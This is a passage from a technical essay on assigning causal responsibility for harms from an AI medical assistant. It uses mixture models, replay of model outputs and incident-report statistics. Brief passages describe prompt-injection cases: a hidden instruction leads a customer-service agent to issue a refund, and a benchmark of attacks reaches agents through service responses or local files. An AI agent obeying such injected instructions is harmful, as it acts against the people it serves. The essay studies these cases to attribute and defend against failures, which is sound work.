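- The spread of W depends only on the type, and is different for every type.

The first condition allows the missing safeguard or the friend's remark to affect the grade directly. The second and third limit these direct effects, and the paper recommends a variable that only the type affects. A danger grade is unlikely to qualify, since the safeguard may make even a harmful answer milder. The remaining condition, on shares, is hard to check when several types are so rare that their shares are all close to zero.

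The paper applies the second theorem to 899 people in the Job Search Intervention Study, which assigned job-search training at random. The two factors are the training and a bachelor's degree, the outcome is confidence about finding a job, and W is a measure of depressive symptoms. The paper relies on the condition that all 16 shares differ and reports "clear separation" between them, but it estimates two of the shares at 4.85% and 4.86%.

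For four of the 16 types, including the most common, the estimate lies outside its own 95% confidence interval. The intervals also seem considerably too narrow. The one for the both-needed type runs from 4.1% to 4.9%, but even if the researchers could have seen everyone's type, a sample of 899 would have given a margin of more than one percentage point either way. Education was not randomised, so the analysis also has to assume that adjusting for eight background characteristics removes all confounding.

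### Fitting the curves

The paper fits the curves with expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for data with a missing label. The algorithm starts with a guess for each type's share and for the average and spread of its W, then repeats two steps.

In the first step, the algorithm calculates how likely each case is to belong to each type that its factors and outcome allow. Suppose the current guess is that one type is four times as common as another, but a case's grade fits the rarer type's curve four times as well. The two types are then equally likely for that case.

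In the second step, the algorithm splits each case between the types in these proportions and recalculates the shares, averages and spreads. It stops when another round changes almost nothing. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better only than similar solutions, so analysts usually try several starting guesses.

### The lung cancer illustration

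For Norwegian men with both exposures and lung cancer, *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* reports that 71.01% of the cancers needed both exposures. Without body weight (W), the cancer rates only place this share between roughly 67% and 79%. The apparent improvement relies on body weights that the researchers generated by computer for 21,319 sampled individuals.

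According to the supplement, the researchers drew 71.01% of the weights for patients with both exposures from a curve for the both-needed type, about 14% from a curve for the smoking-only type, and the rest from three smaller curves. The headline result is therefore the number they put in. Only 141 patients had both exposures, so even if every patient's type were known, chance would typically move the figure by about four percentage points. The illustration shows what the method's output looks like, but it is not evidence about smoking and asbestos.

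The first theorem would also separate the weights of the five cancer patients exposed to asbestos alone into three curves, each with its own average and spread. The paper reports that a standard measure of model fit favours monotonicity in this example, but the simulated weights came from only the six monotone types.

The paper's Example 1 uses the type probabilities to divide responsibility between a tobacco company and an asbestos company. It assigns 51.84% to asbestos and 45.52% to smoking, but these figures are swapped. The larger figure includes all of the 14.16% of cancers that needed only smoking, which the paper's Table 3 attributes entirely to smoking. Anyone who followed the text would assign the asbestos company about six percentage points too much responsibility. The equal-split shares that Luo and colleagues calculated from the cancer rates alone, without W, are nearly the same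 but are assigned to the correct companies.

A second illustration uses a quality-of-life score as W. The reported share of cancers with both exposures that needed both is again 71.01%, but the population shares in the same table imply about 23%.

The paper also uses each patient's W to refine that patient's probabilities. It concludes that most patients with both exposures who weigh more than 82.5 kg have cancers caused by smoking alone, which it links to their stronger constitutions. However, the simulated smoking-only patients weigh 68 kg on average, 2 kg less than the both-needed patients. They make up most of the heaviest patients only because the researchers gave their weights more than twice the spread. Similarly, an analyst who assumed a wide spread of danger grades for one type would assign most of the extreme answers to that type.

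### When a secondary outcome would change the answer

In the running example, the harm rates already limit the both-needed share to between 76% and 80%, so W could narrow that range by only a few points. W could help much more if each factor often caused harm by itself. For example, if the harm rate is 0.1% with neither factor, 4% with either alone and 8% with both, then ν can be anywhere from 0.1% to 4% under monotonicity and no confounding.

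| Type | If ν = 0.1% | If ν = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 1.25% | 50% |
| Prompt-only | 48.75% | 0% |
| Model-only | 48.75% | 0% |
| Either-enough | 0% | 48.75% |
| Always harmful | 1.25% | 1.25% |

At one extreme, nearly every harm needed just one of the factors, and the other made no difference. At the other extreme, half of the harms needed both, and nearly all the rest would have happened with either one alone. The equal-split rule gives the model and the prompt 49.4% each in both cases, so W would not change how a court using this rule divides responsibility.

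A court might need the secondary outcome if its rule for dividing responsibility is unbalanced. If the model bears three quarters of the responsibility whenever both factors were active, its share ranges from 50% at the lowest ν to 74% at the highest. In the running example, the range is only two percentage points.

The first theorem is of little practical use at these rates because the two factors cause harm equally often. The table shows the sizes of the curves for two possible values of ν, as shares of the harmful outputs with both factors. The types are in a different order in the two columns because the analyst sees only the sizes.

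| | ν = 3% | ν = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curve | 37.5% (both-needed) | 36.25% (prompt-only) |
| Second | 36.25% (either-enough) | 36.25% (model-only) |
| Third | 12.5% (prompt-only) | 13.75% (both-needed) |
| Fourth | 12.5% (model-only) | 12.5% (either-enough) |
| Smallest | 1.25% (always harmful) | 1.25% (always harmful) |

The sizes differ by at most 1.25 points, and they are identical for harmful outputs with only one factor. A small error in measuring the curves could therefore change the both-needed share from 37.5% to 13.75%. If the harm rates were 4.1% with each factor alone and 8.1% with both, two different mixtures could give exactly the same sizes. The theorem as stated omits this exception.

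The ambiguity disappears if each type has its own average W that stays the same whichever factors are present. Apart from the always-harmful curve, only the either-enough curve would then appear in the same place for both single-factor groups. But this again requires a grade that neither the safeguard nor the remark affects directly.

### When the curves overlap

Even when a mixture has a unique solution in theory, that solution can be very hard to estimate. Feller, Greif and colleagues (2016), in *Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone*, studied an easier problem with only two normal curves. They gave the estimation method the correct size and spread of both curves, so it only had to estimate the two averages.

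When the averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the method was as likely to put them in the wrong order as in the right one, even with 5,000 cases. At half a standard deviation and 200 cases, it was about equally likely to find no difference, the wrong order or the right order. At three quarters of a standard deviation and 2,000 cases, it succeeded only about 70% of the time.

More data can make the results more misleading for a while, because the confidence interval tightens around an estimate with the wrong sign. Feller and colleagues found that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did not solve the problem. They recommend testing each possible difference between the averages separately and reporting every value that its test does not reject. For the medical assistant, the resulting interval for ν could well be no narrower than the one from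 the harm rates.

The robustness checks in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* look more encouraging. The researchers simulated W with five kinds of random error, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones, but always fitted normal curves. With 500 cases, the estimated share of each type among harmed people with both exposures was off by at most 2.3 percentage points on average with any of the five.

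The errors were much larger when the researchers used W to refine the type probabilities. Among harmed people with both exposures and W in the lowest third, the average error in the both-needed share reached 28 points. Among unharmed people with neither exposure, errors in a type's share reached 45 points. A company might therefore get a reasonable estimate of how many harmful answers needed both factors, but it should not use the grade of one answer to decide which type the man with the tight chest belongs to.

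Even the smaller errors come from a favourable test, because all six types were common in the simulated population and the curves were fairly far apart. In the running example, the model-only and either-enough types each make up at most 4% of the harms with both factors, and nobody knows how far apart their curves are.

### What could serve as W for an AI system

A useful W must differ between response types, which concern what would have happened with another model or prompt. Most records of an AI output describe only what did happen, so they can be connected to response types only indirectly. A company could plausibly record the three candidates below, but the robustness checks used simulated data, not AI logs, so the checks cannot show that any of the candidates would work.

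A doctor could grade the severity of each harmful answer from 1 (mildly dangerous) to 5 (life-threatening). This would help if the reason an answer went wrong affected how bad it was. For example, unusual symptoms that mislead both versions of the model might also lead to worse advice. But a both-needed conversation and a prompt-only one would get the same grade if both ended with advice to wait until Monday.

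The company can look for a link between grade and type by comparing grades across the four combinations of model and prompt. All the harmful outputs produced with neither factor are of the always-harmful type, compared with only 1% of those produced with both. If grades have the same distribution in these two groups, they are probably of little use for inferring type. A difference would be less informative, because the safeguard and the prompt can also affect the grade directly.

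A five-point grade cannot follow a bell curve, which describes a variable that can take infinitely many values. The paper's simulations include one error distribution with only two values, but they add those errors to averages that vary continuously with other characteristics, so the simulations do not test a scale as coarse as five points.

Grades may also cluster for reasons unrelated to response types. Bad advice about chest pain is usually more dangerous than bad advice about a rash, so the grades may form one cluster for each complaint. The algorithm would treat these clusters as types. The paper suggests testing whether the data support six separate curves, but that test cannot distinguish a cluster of chest-pain cases from a response type. Adjusting for the complaint would help only with differences the company has recorded.

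Other methods assume less about the shape of the distribution. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) reports that three independent measurements per case are enough if no type's distribution is a combination of the others. Three doctors' grades of the same answer would not be independent in this sense, because the doctors would tend to agree for reasons other than the answer's type.

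*Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (Jiang and Ding, 2020) uses an additional variable that is unrelated to the outcome once the type is known. If the outcome is the danger grade, the patient's complaint could be this variable only if chest pain and rashes led to equally serious errors within each type, which is unlikely.

Many companies run a safety classifier, a second model that estimates how likely an answer is to be unsafe. Its score is easy to record as a secondary outcome and has many possible values. But a classifier that takes only the answer as input can distinguish types only through differences in the text, so it gives two identical answers the same score even if the safeguard would have prevented one and not the other.

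Such scores often bunch near 0 or 1, so normal curves may fit them badly. The algorithm could mistake one type with skewed scores for two types, and might then merge two real types because the total number is fixed. Transforming the scores can reduce the skew, but it doesn't help if the company used the same score to decide which answers count as harmful, because that cuts off the lower end of every curve.

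A classifier is much more useful if it is part of the missing safeguard. Suppose the safeguard blocks every answer with a score above some threshold. The company can run the classifier on the logged answer and see whether the safeguard would have blocked it. If the safeguard changes nothing before this final check, the result reveals one of the missing potential outcomes without the need to separate a mixture.

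The secondary outcome could be the fraction of reruns that are harmful. The company would run each conversation again several times with the same model and prompt, and count the harmful answers. If every conversation of a given type had the same chance of producing a harmful answer, the counts would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The paper lists the binomial distribution as an alternative to the normal distribution.

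However, separating K types requires at least 2K − 1 trials per case, according to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021). The five types in the group with both factors therefore need nine reruns of each conversation. Without monotonicity there are eight types, which need 15. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains that with fewer reruns, even an unlimited number of cases is not enough to recover the mixture.

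The same rule applies to a five-point severity grade if the analyst treats it as a count from 0 to 4. The grade is then equivalent to four trials, which can separate only two types.

Nine reruns are feasible, but the binomial assumption is doubtful because conversations of the same type may go wrong at different rates. Among conversations where both the model and the prompt were needed, one might go wrong in 20% of runs and another in 90%, depending on the symptoms. The algorithm could count these as two types, and more reruns would only make the false distinction clearer.

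The count also measures how reliably the model and prompt together cause harm, not whether both were needed. A conversation that goes wrong in nine out of ten reruns might go wrong just as often with the safeguard restored, or it might never go wrong. To find out, the company would have to rerun it with the safeguard, and it could then compare the results directly instead of inferring the type from a mixture.

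## Rerunning the model: what replay adds when outputs are random

Replay here means rerunning a recorded interaction with the model, the prompt or one step changed. A doctor can't treat the same patient both with and without a drug, so probabilities of causation usually rest on rates across many people. A company can come much closer to making that comparison with a chatbot. It can send the message about the tight chest a thousand times to the model without the safeguard and a thousand times to the model with it, then count the dangerous answers from each.

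### Harm rates for one conversation

Replay gives harm rates for the conversation in dispute instead of an average over 100,000 conversations. How much this helps depends on whether outcomes vary mainly between conversations or between runs of the same conversation. At one extreme, 10,000 of the conversations with an adverse prompt and no safeguard produce harm on every run, and the other 90,000 never do. If the safeguarded model is equally consistent, one rerun with the safeguard shows whether it would have prevented a given harm. At the other extreme, every conversation produces harm in 10% of runs without the safeguard and in 2% with it, so replaying any one of them only gives the company the rates it already had.

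The company can find out which extreme is closer to the truth by rerunning the 10,000 harmful conversations unchanged. At the first extreme, all of them produce harmful outputs again, and at the second, only about one in ten does.

Replay also removes a problem with the logged rates, which is that people who play down their symptoms might have harder cases. When the company deletes the friend's remark from the man's message and reruns the model, the symptoms stay the same, so any change in the harm rate beyond sampling error comes from deleting the remark. The company still has to choose the reference prompt, and deleting the remark may give a different rate from replacing it with a neutral sentence.

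### What more reruns cannot settle

Suppose the man's message leads to harm in 10% of runs without the safeguard and 2% with it. As with the logged rates, PN depends on the overlap, which here means how often both models would go wrong on the same occasion. A fresh run of the safeguarded model is a different occasion, so reruns do not reveal the overlap. Three assumptions about chance give three answers:

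- If both models share the same chance events, in such a way that the safeguarded model never does worse, PN is 80%.
- If the two models' draws are independent, the safeguarded model also goes wrong on 2% of the occasions when the other one does, and PN is 98%.
- If the two models never go wrong on the same occasion, PN is 100%.

A million reruns of each version would fix both harm rates almost exactly, and all three values of PN would still fit the data.

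How much the assumption about chance matters varies with the rates. No confounding holds by design in a replay, so Tian and Pearl's simple bounds give the lowest and highest PN in this table:

| Harmful runs without safeguard | Harmful runs with safeguard | Lowest PN | PN with independent draws | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 94% | 95% | 100% |
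| 90% | 60% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 80% | 98% | 100% |

Replay is most useful when one version almost always fails and the other almost never does, and least useful when both fail about half the time.

The assumption also affects the probability that the harm needed both factors, and how responsibility divides. Suppose replaying the man's message under all four combinations of model and prompt gives harmful answers at the running example's rates of 10%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Under monotonicity, the probability that both factors were needed is between 76% and 80%. With independent draws it is 97%, because each of the other three combinations would very probably have given a safe answer. The equal-split shares are 42% for the model and 57% for the prompt under monotonicity, and 49% and 51% with independent draws.

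### Whether chance is part of the situation

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In their 1989 paper on the probability of causation, Robins and Greenland modeled each person as having a risk of disease instead of a fixed outcome. Tian and Pearl cite the paper to show that, even without confounding, probabilities of causation depend on the mechanism connecting cause and effect, which can't be determined from outcome rates alone.

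In Tian and Pearl's framework, a variable U contains everything that determines the outcome. For a patient, this includes physiology, medical history and the manner of the exposure. Probabilities express our ignorance of U, and once U is fixed, so is every potential outcome. They add that using the bounds to predict the effect of a later action requires assuming that U stays constant in the meantime. They consider this assumption reasonable for machines and for patients' genetic traits, less reasonable for economies, and false for quantum systems, where the randomness is intrinsic.

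Rerunning the model on the man's message draws new random numbers, so U stays the same across runs only if it excludes those numbers. When the randomness is intrinsic, Tian and Pearl use the probability that each outcome still has once the situation is known. If the situation is the man's message, PN is 98%, because the safeguarded model answers that message safely in 98% of runs.

But a chatbot's randomness usually comes from numbers that a computer calculates with a formula, and a company could store those numbers. If U includes them, there is a definite answer to what the safeguarded model would have written with the same numbers. That answer depends, though, on how the software turns random numbers into words.

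Suppose the whole reply turns on one word, which tells the man to wait, go to hospital or answer a further question:

| Model | "Wait" | "Go" | "Ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missing | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Safeguard present | 2% | 90% | 8% |

One simple way to sample a word is to draw a number between 0 and 100 and count along the list of words until their probabilities add up to more than that number. With the words in the order shown, the model without the safeguard produces "wait" for numbers below 10, and the safeguarded model does so for numbers below 2. The second range lies entirely within the first, so PN is 80%. If the list instead starts with "go", followed by "wait", the model without the safeguard produces "wait" for numbers from 60 to 70, and the safeguarded model does so for numbers from 90 to 92. These ranges don't overlap, so PN rises to 100%, even though the order of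 the list has nothing to do with medical safety.

### Reusing the noise: the Gumbel-max method

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, reject that method because of its sensitivity to order, and use one called Gumbel-max instead. It produces text as follows:

1. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The logarithm of this probability is the token's score.
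2. The software draws a separate random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and adds it to the score.
3. The token with the highest total comes next in the text. Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.
4. The software repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

All the chance is now in the added numbers, the noise. To construct a counterfactual answer, an analyst replaces the model's scores with those of the reference model and keeps the noise. In the one-word example, suppose the noise was 2.5 for "wait", 0.3 for "go" and 0.1 for "ask":

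| Score plus noise | "Wait" | "Go" | "Ask" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missing | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | "Wait" |
| Safeguard present | −1.4 | 0.2 | −2.4 | "Go" |

On this occasion the safeguard would have prevented the harm. If the noise for "wait" had been 4.5, either model would have output that word, so the safeguard would have made no difference.

The analyst needs to know the noise. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory, and regenerate the noise from it. Without such a record, Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced the observed text. For each token in the text, they draw a winning total, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract each token's score from its total. Many sets of noise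 fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual answers. The procedure also requires the model's probabilities for every token, which a user suing the developer is unlikely to have.

In one test, Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 texts in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. When they regenerated them using the edited model and the same noise, 54.6% said Rome and 45.4% still said Paris. The 54.6% estimates the PN, the probability that the model would not have said Paris if it had been edited.

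### Why the method fixes the answer by convention

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability. Under the new model, the sampler can pick a different token only if that token's probability has risen relative to that of the token originally picked. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, token A has a probability of 60% and token B has 40%, and the sampler picks A. If the new model gives A 70% and B 30%, the sampler must also pick A in the counterfactual.

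In the one-word example, the safeguard makes "wait" less likely relative to both alternatives. The safeguarded model can therefore produce "wait" only when the other model does too, so PN is exactly 80%. Ravfogel and colleagues describe stability as a generalisation of monotonicity to more than two outcomes. Using the method therefore means assuming monotonicity again for each word choice, and that is the assumption most favourable to the developer.

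Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms would leave each text's probability unchanged but lead to different counterfactuals. They prove that if the sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each score and picks the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel. They justify this form of sampler by arguing that researchers have long used it to model human choices. Chatzi and colleagues also report Haugh and Singal's objection that stability needs a justification from the field where it is applied.

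Precedent and simplicity are good reasons to use the method for studying models, but weak reasons to prefer 80% to 98% in a dispute about harm. Even if the company's software uses Gumbel noise, an engineer could replace it with another sampler without changing the probability of any answer. This would alter PN without affecting patients' safety.

In a long answer, the method's PN for the harm may rise from 80% towards the 98% that independent draws give. Once two texts differ, the noise at each position applies to a different choice of words, so it probably acts more and more like fresh noise. Chatzi and colleagues asked a model for a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentences stayed the same, but the ending changed from loss to a reunion with a lost love.

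### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that replay should not work at the level of tokens. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the token noise from the first scene makes the model more likely to choose option 2 in the second, even though hiding from the bear suggests caution.

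Their method first classifies the meaning of the observed answer, for example as cautious or bold. It then infers the chance factors behind that meaning and carries them over to the new situation, which gives a probability for each meaning there. Finally, it reweights the model's possible answers in the new situation to match these probabilities. The method needs only sampled answers, so someone without access to the model's internal probabilities could use it.

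Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 short biographies, after altering a model to write about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token noise. When they changed a word in the opening of online comments, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with token noise.

For the medical assistant, comparing meanings would be an improvement because it would treat "wait until Monday" and "there's no rush" as the same advice, but it doesn't determine PN. Pona and colleagues count the method as successful when observing a meaning makes that meaning more likely in the counterfactual answer. If the meaning is "dangerous advice", success raises the safeguarded model's chance of a dangerous answer above 2% and so lowers PN below 98%. They also prove that their counterfactuals, averaged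 over all the chance factors, reproduce the ordinary rates. This requirement is sensible, but it means reruns cannot test whether the method has the overlap right.

An expert who relies only on reruns should therefore report a range of 80% to 100% for the man's message. To report a narrower range, the expert would have to justify one particular way of sharing randomness between the models.

### Replaying a chain of steps

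Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as search engines or booking systems. A harmful step may follow from an earlier decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey and then issues it. Blaming the step that issued the refund misses the earlier decision to obey. Asking another language model to find the faulty step from the transcript works badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark Shah cites.

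Shah's software can instead intervene in a run by forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the conversation so far, or switching to another model from a chosen step onwards. Its basic operation is resampling, which keeps the earlier steps, redraws one step from the same model, and lets the agent continue from there. Repeating this many times shows how often the run still ends badly.

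Resampling a step also redraws everything after it, including the later step that decided the outcome, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

This rule finds a single step, but some failures happen only when two steps go wrong. Shah tested an artificial three-step system in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling the later one lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Resampling the earlier one also resamples the later one and lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 91 points. The two drops add up to 161 points, although resampling can lower the rate by at most 91. The PNs of the missing safeguard and the adverse prompt add up to more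 than 100% for the same reason.

If the other step is also redrawn each time and redrawn steps rarely go wrong, the failure almost never occurs, whether or not the step under study keeps its original error. Each effect is then close to zero instead. Shah uses the Shapley value to average over these situations. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each, and about 0 for the third. This shows that the calculation works when the right answer is known, but Shah validated it only on artificial systems.

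Resampling also uses the same model's usual behavior as its reference condition. If the model without the safeguard gives the same dangerous advice on every run, redrawing that advice changes nothing, so the step appears to have no effect and the model appears not to be responsible. The company has to switch to the reference model to test the model factor and edit the prompt to test the prompt factor.

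A replay can identify a cause only if it varies that cause. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated payment agents that lost money, sometimes because a message from another system never arrived. A method that changed only the agents' steps attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 cases with such a fault. In 70 of these cases there were two faults, each enough to cause the loss, and repairing one message at a time showed no effect. Repairing messages in combination identified the causes every time. The agents were fixed programs, which made replay exact, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on language models. Repairing one fault at a time would still fail for language models in cases of the either-enough type, like these 70. For a conversation of that type, the company must also replay the safeguarded model with the ordinary prompt.

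Some work described as replay does not rerun the whole process. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step in a failed run and checks whether the result becomes correct. On three of its four benchmarks, including one on medical questions, it predicts the new result instead of executing the remaining steps. It also counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements succeeds. This test is lenient when outputs are random. If each rerun had a 30% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three would succeed 66% of the time.

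### Whether the replay matches the original

Even a complete rerun may start from the wrong state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a test environment partway through a task, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. The environment's tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

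The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, and each restored run started with the same random seed as the original. Even so, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one. The snapshots had not recorded how many random numbers the original run had already used, so each restored run started again from the beginning of the random sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original at both failure rates.

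Neither comparing restored copies nor checking the task's final result would have revealed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot matched in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final result never changed because the script kept retrying a failed tool until it worked. Nobody knows how much such errors would affect a language model, which might respond to a failed tool by trying something else.

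Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on someone else's servers. Shah notes that rounding errors and the number of requests processed together can change the output even when the software always picks the most likely token. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The hosted result rests on only four pairs, and the service may have ignored the seed.

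They recommend that anyone who explains a failure by replay report how well an unchanged rerun agrees with the original, and distinguish two standards. Exact replay reproduces the same run, which a Gumbel-max counterfactual requires. Distributional replay only has to reproduce the same rates, which is enough for the bounds on PN. The company could check the second standard by rerunning a random sample of logged conversations unchanged. If 10% of them were originally harmful, about 10% of the reruns should be too. Rerunning only the harmful conversations would not be a valid check, because a random failure often will not recur.

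### What replay cannot reach

Replay requires the original model. If the provider has deleted its weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can measure its harm rate on the man's message. A newer model under the same product name is no substitute, and neither is the same model with different standing instructions or filters. A company that wants to defend itself with replay needs to keep the weights, standing instructions, filters and sampling settings.

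Tools also complicate replay. A web page that misled the assistant in March may have changed by June, and sending a payment or an email again could cause new harm. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that return reproducible results, and leave out real tools with side effects. A company can replay the tool results it recorded, but the log will have no matching result if the reference model searches for something else.

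Actions that have already changed the world also limit where a replay can start. If an agent cancelled a patient's appointment by mistake, deleting the mistake from the conversation but leaving the calendar empty creates a situation that would never have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of such an error requires starting the replay before the error happened.

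In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the original model wrote. If the safeguarded model's second reply includes a question about breathlessness, the man's recorded third message may no longer make sense. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated a model's calls in another test, 52 of 56 had already diverged from the original run. The company can keep the user's messages fixed, but this leaves out any effect of the model on the user. It can instead use another model to generate the user's messages, but then the result depends on how closely they match what a frightened man would write.

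The company also cannot rerun what he did after the last answer. Suppose he already meant to stay at home, and people like him follow correct advice as rarely as in the symptom-checker experiment described earlier. Then even a safeguard that was certain to produce a safe answer would have had only about a 37% chance of sending him to hospital. The chance is much higher if he was about to leave for the hospital when the assistant told him to wait.

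## What incident logs can and cannot establish

The calculations for the medical assistant started from a complete table of a million conversations. An injured user's lawyer won't have that table, and the company may not either. A dispute is more likely to start with a few reports of harm, and what they can establish depends on which other records exist. The table below lists the records from weakest to strongest. Traffic means the number of conversations with each combination of model and prompt, whether or not they went wrong.

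| Record | What it determines | PN of the missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | The number of reports for each combination | 0–100% |
| Reports and traffic | The ratios between the harm rates, if people report harm equally often for every combination | At least 80%, if there is no confounding |
| Full usage logs | The observed harm rates | 80–100%, if there is no confounding |
| Logs and replay | The observed harm rates and the rates under intervention | An interval that allows for confounding |

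### Reports without traffic

Suppose 1% of the harmful answers in the running example lead to a report. A public database then contains 4 reports with neither factor, 20 with only the missing safeguard, 20 with only the adverse prompt and 100 with both.

Among adverse prompts, the model without the safeguard has five times as many reports as the model with it. This reflects a real difference, because each version received 100,000 adverse prompts. If the version without the safeguard had received 500,000, the two would have the same rate of reported harm. If it had received a million, the safeguarded version would have twice the rate of the other. The reports would be identical in all three cases, so on their own they are compatible with any PN from 0 to 100%.

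Two factors can also have equal report counts when one causes harm more often. The database has 20 reports for each factor alone, although the adverse prompt alone causes harm four times as often as the missing safeguard alone. The counts match only because ordinary prompts are four times as common as adverse ones.

The reports do determine one quantity, the multiplicative measure of interaction, if both versions of the model receive the same mix of prompts. The traffic then cancels out, and the measure is (100 × 4) / (20 × 20) = 1. It is also 1 in the complete table, even though at least three quarters of the harms that occurred with both factors present needed both.

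Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered the problem of missing denominators with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs of AI agents on paired tasks, one harmless and one containing an attack. They wanted to know how the malicious content behind unsafe actions reaches the agents, and could classify the route for 266 of the 300 pairs. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks on these tasks, the content arrived in a response from a service the agent was using. In the rest, it came from a local source, such as a file or the agent's memory.

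The benchmark placed the malicious content in a service response in 225 of the 266 pairs, or 84.6%, so about that share of successful attacks would come through services even if agents were equally vulnerable to attacks through services and local sources. A high share therefore doesn't show that agents are too trusting of online services. Attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time through services and 56.5% of the time through local sources. After adjustment for the type of attack and the risky behaviour involved, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could be the more dangerous one.

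Even with the denominators, the two groups were not fully comparable. Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless tasks in the service group and 8.8% of those in the local group, so the tasks differed even without an attack. The records were also uneven, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find where the agent first encountered the malicious content in 97% of the service attacks but only 69% of the local ones. Among those runs, the order reversed, and local attacks succeeded more often (66% against 58%). Pakhomov and Nijkamp drew no conclusion about which route is more dangerous.

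### What traffic counts add

If the company publishes its traffic, anyone can turn the reports into rates:

| Model | Prompt | Reports | Conversations | Reports per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard present | Ordinary | 4 | 400,000 | 1 |
| Safeguard missing | Ordinary | 20 | 400,000 | 5 |
| Safeguard present | Adverse | 20 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Safeguard missing | Adverse | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |

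The true harm rates are a hundred times higher, but this does not matter for PN under monotonicity or for the equal-split shares. Let q be the fraction of harms that people report. Every rate in the formulas is then multiplied by q:

PN of the missing safeguard = 1 − q·r₀₁ / (q·r₁₁) = 1 − 20/100 = 80%

Model's share = (q·r₁₁ + q·r₁₀ − q·r₀₁ − q·r₀₀) / (2q·r₁₁) = (100 + 5 − 20 − 1) / 200 = 42%

Since q cancels, nobody needs to know it. The same reasoning gives the prompt's 57% share and the range of 76% to 80% for harms that needed both factors. The company could publish only the proportions, here 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, without revealing its total traffic.

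Under-reporting lowers the estimated probability of sufficiency (PS), because PS depends on the size of the harm rates as well as their ratios. For adverse prompts, the PS of the missing safeguard estimated from reports would be 0.08%, when the true figure is at least 8.2%. A database with traffic counts can therefore support a claim that the missing safeguard caused a harm, but it greatly understates how dangerous the model is.

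Sampling error is also considerable with only 144 reports. The 95% confidence intervals are about 68% to 88% for the model's PN and about 37% to 47% for its share.

A larger sample would not help if people report some combinations more often than others. The table shows what an analyst would calculate from the reports in four situations that have the same true harm rates.

| How often people report harm | Model's PN | Model's share | Prompt's share |
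|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often for all combinations | 80% | 42% | 57% |
| Twice as often when both factors are present | 90% | 46% | 53.5% |
| Half as often when both factors are present | 60% | 34% | 64% |
| Twice as often after any adverse prompt | 80% | 41% | 58.5% |

In the second row, the database contains 200 joint reports instead of 100, which halves the estimated proportion of harms that would have occurred with the safeguard. In the last row, the distortion affects both versions of the model equally, so it cancels out of the model's PN. For that figure, the analyst only has to ask whether users who wrote adverse prompts were equally likely to report harm from either version.

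Some harmed users may be more likely to report than others. News coverage of a missing safeguard could prompt more users of that version to come forward. But users who played down their symptoms may blame themselves and stay silent, perhaps more often if nobody has told them that a safeguard was missing.

An analyst can calculate how large the difference in reporting rates would have to be to change the conclusion. The relative risk calculated from the reports is 5. If people were 2.5 times as likely to report harm from the version without the safeguard, the true relative risk would be 2 and the lower bound on PN would fall to 50%. If they were five times as likely, it would fall to zero. A 2.5-fold difference seems plausible for a product in the news.

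### Full usage logs

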